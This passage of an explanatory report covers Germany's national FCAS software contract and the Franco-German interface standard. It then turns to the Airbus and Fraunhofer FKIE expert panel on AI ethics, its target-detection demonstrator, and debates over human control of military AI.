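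The handover is useful to other suppliers only if they can get the interface specifications and a fair chance to connect their products. Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz are already subcontractors. Airbus lost the competition for the main contract but could still supply modules or aircraft that use the software. Thales, which was a main partner in the joint cloud, is not among the subcontractors that The Next Web lists, so the July standard may matter more to French companies than the German contract does.

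The software is also at an early stage. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the delivery as a first release. It came only four months after the committee's approval, which suggests that Helsing had done some of the work beforehand. The next step is to develop the code further and test it on the experimental aircraft. Those tests should show whether modules from different companies are as easy to exchange as intended.

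### Can separate systems still work together?

Dumont fears that any later European agreement would amount to France joining a system Germany had already designed and paid for. He also points to a planned German military communications network, which Airbus, the satellite maker OHB and the arms company Rheinmetall want to build by 2029 with €10 billion in backing. It would connect fighters, tanks and soldiers without relying on IRIS², the EU's planned satellite network.

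His concern is reasonable, because changing an interface becomes more expensive once several aircraft use it. But Germany's modular system should be easier to adapt to a common standard, provided the two countries agree on one soon. In July they also promised to explore how IRIS² and Germany's future satellites could work together.

France has less need to accept a German design than this argument implies. It could develop its own connections between the Rafale F5 and its combat drone, using some of the work that Bellanger values. Spain's position is less clear. Indra belongs to a group of Spanish companies working with Airbus on the next fighter, but Spain was not a party to the July agreement on the standard.

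## What did the ethics panel on AI do, and how much could it change?

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and information processing, set up an expert panel on AI ethics in 2019. Its founding aim was that a responsible human would keep full control of the combat cloud, which Airbus also promised. Over the next four years, the panel debated how AI might help to select targets, and its work led to a white paper and a demonstrator. But it could only give advice, and its published minutes do not record any design requirement that changed as a result.

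### Who sat on it and what they agreed

The panel first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, according to FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, its own record of meetings. The public launch followed on 14 May 2020. In its press release, *Future Combat Air System* (2020), Airbus called the panel independent, stressed that its members were unpaid, and asked it to "define and propose" ethical and legal "guard rails". Janes (2020) counted 17 experts and reported that the panel would last as long as the programme.

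The panel's members included the novelist Nora Bossong, the theologian Ellen Ueberschär and security researchers such as Frank Sauer and Ulrike Franke. Officials from the German defence and foreign ministries also took part. *Ethics of defence*, the panel's joint FCAS Forum article, has 18 signatories, including three Airbus managers, one of whom was Thomas Grohs, the company's chief engineer for FCAS. Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, and Florian Keisinger of Airbus led the meetings.

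The panel's early decisions were about how to work. Members chose to work openly and focus on engineering, then to concentrate on standards and certification, and in April 2021 to build a demonstrator (Koch and Grohs, *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, 2023). They made much less progress on what AI should be allowed to do. In October 2020 Grohs told the panel that there was no ethical guideline for how far the system could take decisions away from its operator (FCAS Forum, *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies*, 2020). At the last recorded meeting, in March 2023, participants were still asking which tasks humans should perform (FCAS Forum, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*, 2023).

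### Eight uses of AI

Nine Airbus engineers, including Azzano and Boria, tried to make the debate more concrete with a white paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, which they presented to the panel in April 2021. They picked eight uses of AI and gave a first opinion on which were ethically sensitive.

| Use | What AI would do | First opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission and revise the plan during it | Could become critical |
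| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find possible targets and work out what they are | Could become critical |
| Situational awareness | Combine information into a common picture of the battle | Could become critical |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft | Could become critical |
| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and help to aim weapons | Could become critical |
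| Cyber security and resilience | Detect unusual or hostile activity in networks | Relatively uncritical |
| Operator training | Help to train the system's operators | Relatively uncritical |
| Reduced life-cycle cost | Analyse data on production, maintenance and logistics | Relatively uncritical |

The engineers warned against treating these categories as fixed, because the uses depend on each other. For example, planning software could take data directly from the common picture of the battle. If AI had mistaken a civilian truck for a missile launcher, the error could change the mission plan before anyone had looked at the truck.

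The engineers then turned to ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. One of the group's 52 members came from Airbus. The checklist has 131 questions in seven chapters. The engineers applied only the chapters on transparency and accountability, and only to one of the eight uses, target detection. They found about 90% of the questions fully applicable, which doesn't mean that the AI would pass. They left the chapter on human agency and oversight for later, although human control was the panel's main concern.

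### Target detection, step by step

The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) presents the panel's test scenario, in which a drone flies ahead of the main force to look for the SA-22, a Russian truck-mounted air-defence system. AI examines the drone's video and marks each vehicle that might be an SA-22. The operator sees a percentage beside each mark, such as 83%, and can open a window that highlights the radar and the cannon. The operator then confirms the target, rejects it or asks for further investigation.

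Mistakes can arise because many civilian and friendly military trucks look like the SA-22, a tarpaulin can hide its weapons, camouflage varies, and some SA-22s are mounted on German trucks.

Even an accurate system can produce many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10 SA-22s and 200 similar trucks (these numbers are invented). If the AI finds 90% of the SA-22s and wrongly marks 5% of the trucks, it will mark 9 real targets and 10 harmless trucks, so more than half of its marks will be wrong. An operator who knew only that the AI "finds 90% of targets" would probably trust it too much.

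Several of the checklist's questions are hard to answer for such a system. One, quoted in the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), is whether the developers continuously assess the quality of the results. They can do this in trials, but in a war nobody may inspect the vehicle that a missile hit. Another question is whether independent third parties can audit the AI. The target-recognition software in the panel's demonstrator belonged to Airbus, and even the team that built the demonstrator had to treat it as a black box.

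### Where the checklist fits badly

At the April 2021 meeting, a participant objected that ALTAI was so general that it applied equally to Facebook and self-driving cars. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), the participant thought that it could not lead to "ethics by design". The panel would have to study each use in detail with pilots and other operators, and give engineers specific requirements.

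More fundamentally, two of the principles behind the checklist fit weapons poorly. One is that AI should neither cause nor worsen harm, but a weapon is meant to cause harm. The other is that developers should be open about what AI can do and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected. An air force cannot explain a strike to its target beforehand, and openness about the AI's weaknesses would help an enemy deceive it.

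The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate to the military aim. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, argued that software could enforce some simple rules, such as a no-fly zone or a ban on automatic attack below a certain probability. But he pointed out that a probability threshold might imply that, for example, two attacks on civilians in every hundred were acceptable. He did not think that software could judge proportionality.

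Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) made a related criticism in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*. They considered checklist items such as transparency and technical robustness to be ordinary quality attributes that software specifications used to include anyway. They preferred IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that turns values into system requirements. Hofstetter, who had helped present the idea for the panel at its first meeting, was not a neutral judge of the standard, because she was responsible for applying it in another German military AI project. The panel was also interested in IEEE 7000, but noted in its 2022 and 2023 minutes that the standard might not fully apply to FCAS.

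### The demonstrator

In August 2021 Fraunhofer FKIE announced that Airbus had hired it and a Munich company, Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, which shows users what its results are based on. The aim was to prepare for the future certification and "ethical approval" of FCAS. FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* promised first results by the end of that year.

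The scenario takes place near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where an enemy protects a power relay station with four SA-22 batteries. Some of the batteries move during the exercise, and two military convoys pass through as a distraction. The user has to check as many marked vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) describe in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* how they built the demonstrator using artificial video from an Airbus pilot-training system. Airbus's recognition software finds vehicles in the video and sorts them by type. A method called LIME produces a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the result.

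LIME tests many altered versions of an image, for instance with some parts covered, and measures how the result changes. It does not need access to the software's inner workings. If covering the radar reduced the AI's confidence from 83% to 40%, while covering the wheels made almost no difference, the radar would stand out on the heat map.

A heat map can show that the software reached a result for a bad reason, such as relying more on the road than on the vehicle, but it cannot prove that a result is right. A dummy radar on an ordinary truck could produce a convincing heat map, and panel members expected enemies to try such tricks. They considered adding data on radio and radar signals as a second source of evidence.

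Former fighter pilots took part in the project, and German air force officers helped choose the scenarios. According to the FCAS Forum's October minutes (2021), the officers thought it hopeless to find the targets in this scenario without AI. The panel discussed version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023.

The demonstrator records its users' reactions. Neither Osswald and colleagues nor the panel's minutes report any test results, so it is unclear whether the heat maps helped users notice errors or only made them more confident. Koch's design included exercises with and without AI support, which would have been a good way to find out.

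Even without results, the demonstrator prompted a useful debate about percentages. In October 2021, some participants thought 80% was high and others thought it was low. One pointed out that rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force, never set a percentage, so the person who confirms the target must be sure and is legally responsible. Another replied that, from an operator's point of view, decisions in fog or under stress rest on probabilities anyway. Both are right, but the second argument depends on the operator knowing what the AI's percentage means, which would take a lot of training.

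### How much control is full control?

At the launch, Fraunhofer's president, Reimund Neugebauer, spoke of "full human control" of the system "at all times and under all circumstances". Azzano and colleagues, who worked on the details, used a looser definition. They accepted as meaningful human control either a human "in the loop", who makes the decisions, or a human "on the loop", who watches the system act and can intervene. The second arrangement corresponds to the faster, veto-only mode of Airbus's combat cloud.

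Time was the main difficulty. When the panel first discussed the scenario, participants objected that a pilot would never have 30 seconds to decide, and that three to five was more realistic. Others answered that good design could give pilots more time, because the system would collect information earlier and take over much of the flying. That is a reasonable answer for a planned attack on trucks, but good design would help much less against an unexpected missile.

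The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records that the panel also asked what should happen if communications failed, but it records no answer. The enemy would be trying to jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that loses contact can no longer receive a veto.

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-based defense systems* (2021), Koch called official German wording about a human in the loop "misleading" and argued that fully automated weapons on drones might be justified, even necessary, in some situations. He considered it essential that a particular person always be responsible.

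In a later *Ethik und Militär* interview, *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*, a speaker identified as W. K., presumably Koch, gives the example of a frigate's defences against low-flying missiles. They run fully automatically because there is so little time, but the commander deliberately switches them on. This account of responsibility is coherent, but it moves the human decision to before the attack, which most people would not consider full control at all times.

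The official German and French positions allowed this approach. In their 2018 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties rejected autonomous weapons "that defy human control" and called for a worldwide ban. In April 2021, the French defence ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions.

Two months later, the two countries submitted a joint paper to UN talks in Geneva. They proposed that states renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. Other weapons with autonomous functions would remain legal if humans kept sufficient control and responsibility, among other conditions. This was progress, since a panel member had described the French and German positions in Geneva as "quite hardened" eight months earlier.

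The joint paper would presumably have put a combat cloud with a pilot's veto in the permitted group, because the pilot belongs to the chain of command, and so would not have ruled out the faster mode. As summarised in the panel's minutes, the proposal did not settle the most important question for FCAS, which was whether a veto within three seconds counts as sufficient control.

### Could the panel influence the programme?

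Supporters valued the panel mainly because it started so early. Koch told Janes that FCAS was the first defence programme in history to have an ethical dimension from the beginning. The panel also had good access to the people in charge. Grohs and whichever general was then running FCAS at the German defence ministry attended every meeting on the panel's list, so they would have heard about a requirement if the members had agreed on one.

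The same access made the panel less independent. Airbus helped convene it, employed the engineers who wrote the white paper, paid for the demonstrator and supplied its recognition software. The members were unpaid and included people with no obvious reason to please Airbus, but they depended on the company for technical information. Most discussion comments in the minutes are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who disagreed with whom.

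At the October 2020 meeting, Sarah Spiekermann, a Vienna professor who helped develop IEEE 7000, said that companies were desperately looking for principles "that they can sell to the press", and doubted that such lists served ethics. Another participant replied that Spiekermann's own method would only produce one more industry list. Her warning was reasonable, since Airbus' *Future Combat Air System FCAS enter the internet of military things* (2023) promoted the combat cloud and presented the panel as the company's way to anchor ethics in the project.

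The panel also remained almost entirely German. It planned to include French and Spanish participants in its meeting on 1 October 2021, but only one came, Colonel Luis Villar, the head of Spain's national FCAS office. He said Spain wanted a larger role. According to the minutes, France had "its own procedures and formats". The lists for the next two meetings include no representative of a French or Spanish institution.

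A panel member warned in 2020 that France would feel excluded if the others involved it too late. There was some distrust on the German side too, where one participant complained that about 80% of the French ethics committee came from the defence ministry. The panel's lists include nobody from Dassault, which leads the fighter, or from Thales and Indra, the two main partners in the cloud. Even if Airbus had adopted all of the panel's advice, these three companies would have had no part in writing it.

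The panel had no formal powers, so it needed someone else to turn its ideas into requirements. Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain that expert groups' recommendations are not binding by themselves, but can gain force through laws, contracts or a company's own commitments. There is little sign that this happened in FCAS. In their March 2023 slides, Koch and Grohs mentioned a new technology roadmap due that July and, with a question mark, the implementation of the panel's findings. After more than three years of work, they apparently did not know whether the planners would use the findings.

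Supporters are right that ethical debate accompanied the programme from the start, but it is much harder to show that ethical demands entered the design. The white paper did reach a wider audience. The European Defence Agency's *TAID White Paper* (2025) gives it a separate entry alongside work by the OECD and the EU's aviation safety agency.

### After March 2023

The panel's last recorded meeting was in Berlin on 31 March 2023, with members of the German parliament invited as guests. The demonstrator paper followed in July. More than three years later, the March minutes were still the newest dated item on the panel's home page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. It is unclear whether the panel still exists, or whether the cancellation of the joint fighter counts as the end of the programme the panel was meant to accompany.

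The panel's principles do not automatically bind CFSN, Germany's national project, or the planned Franco-German standard. Germany could write them into Helsing's contract, but it is unclear whether it has. Helsing does not appear on the panel's lists of participants, and the demonstrator's recognition software belongs to Airbus. Some obligations apply regardless of the panel. For example, the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

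The panel's work may be most useful for the standard, since French and German aircraft would probably share how certain their AI is about a target. A French pilot who receives a German drone's report of "83%" needs to know how the software calculated that number and how often such reports are wrong. Participants in the October 2021 meeting disagreed about what such percentages mean even to a single operator, and the problem is harder when the software and the pilot come from different countries.
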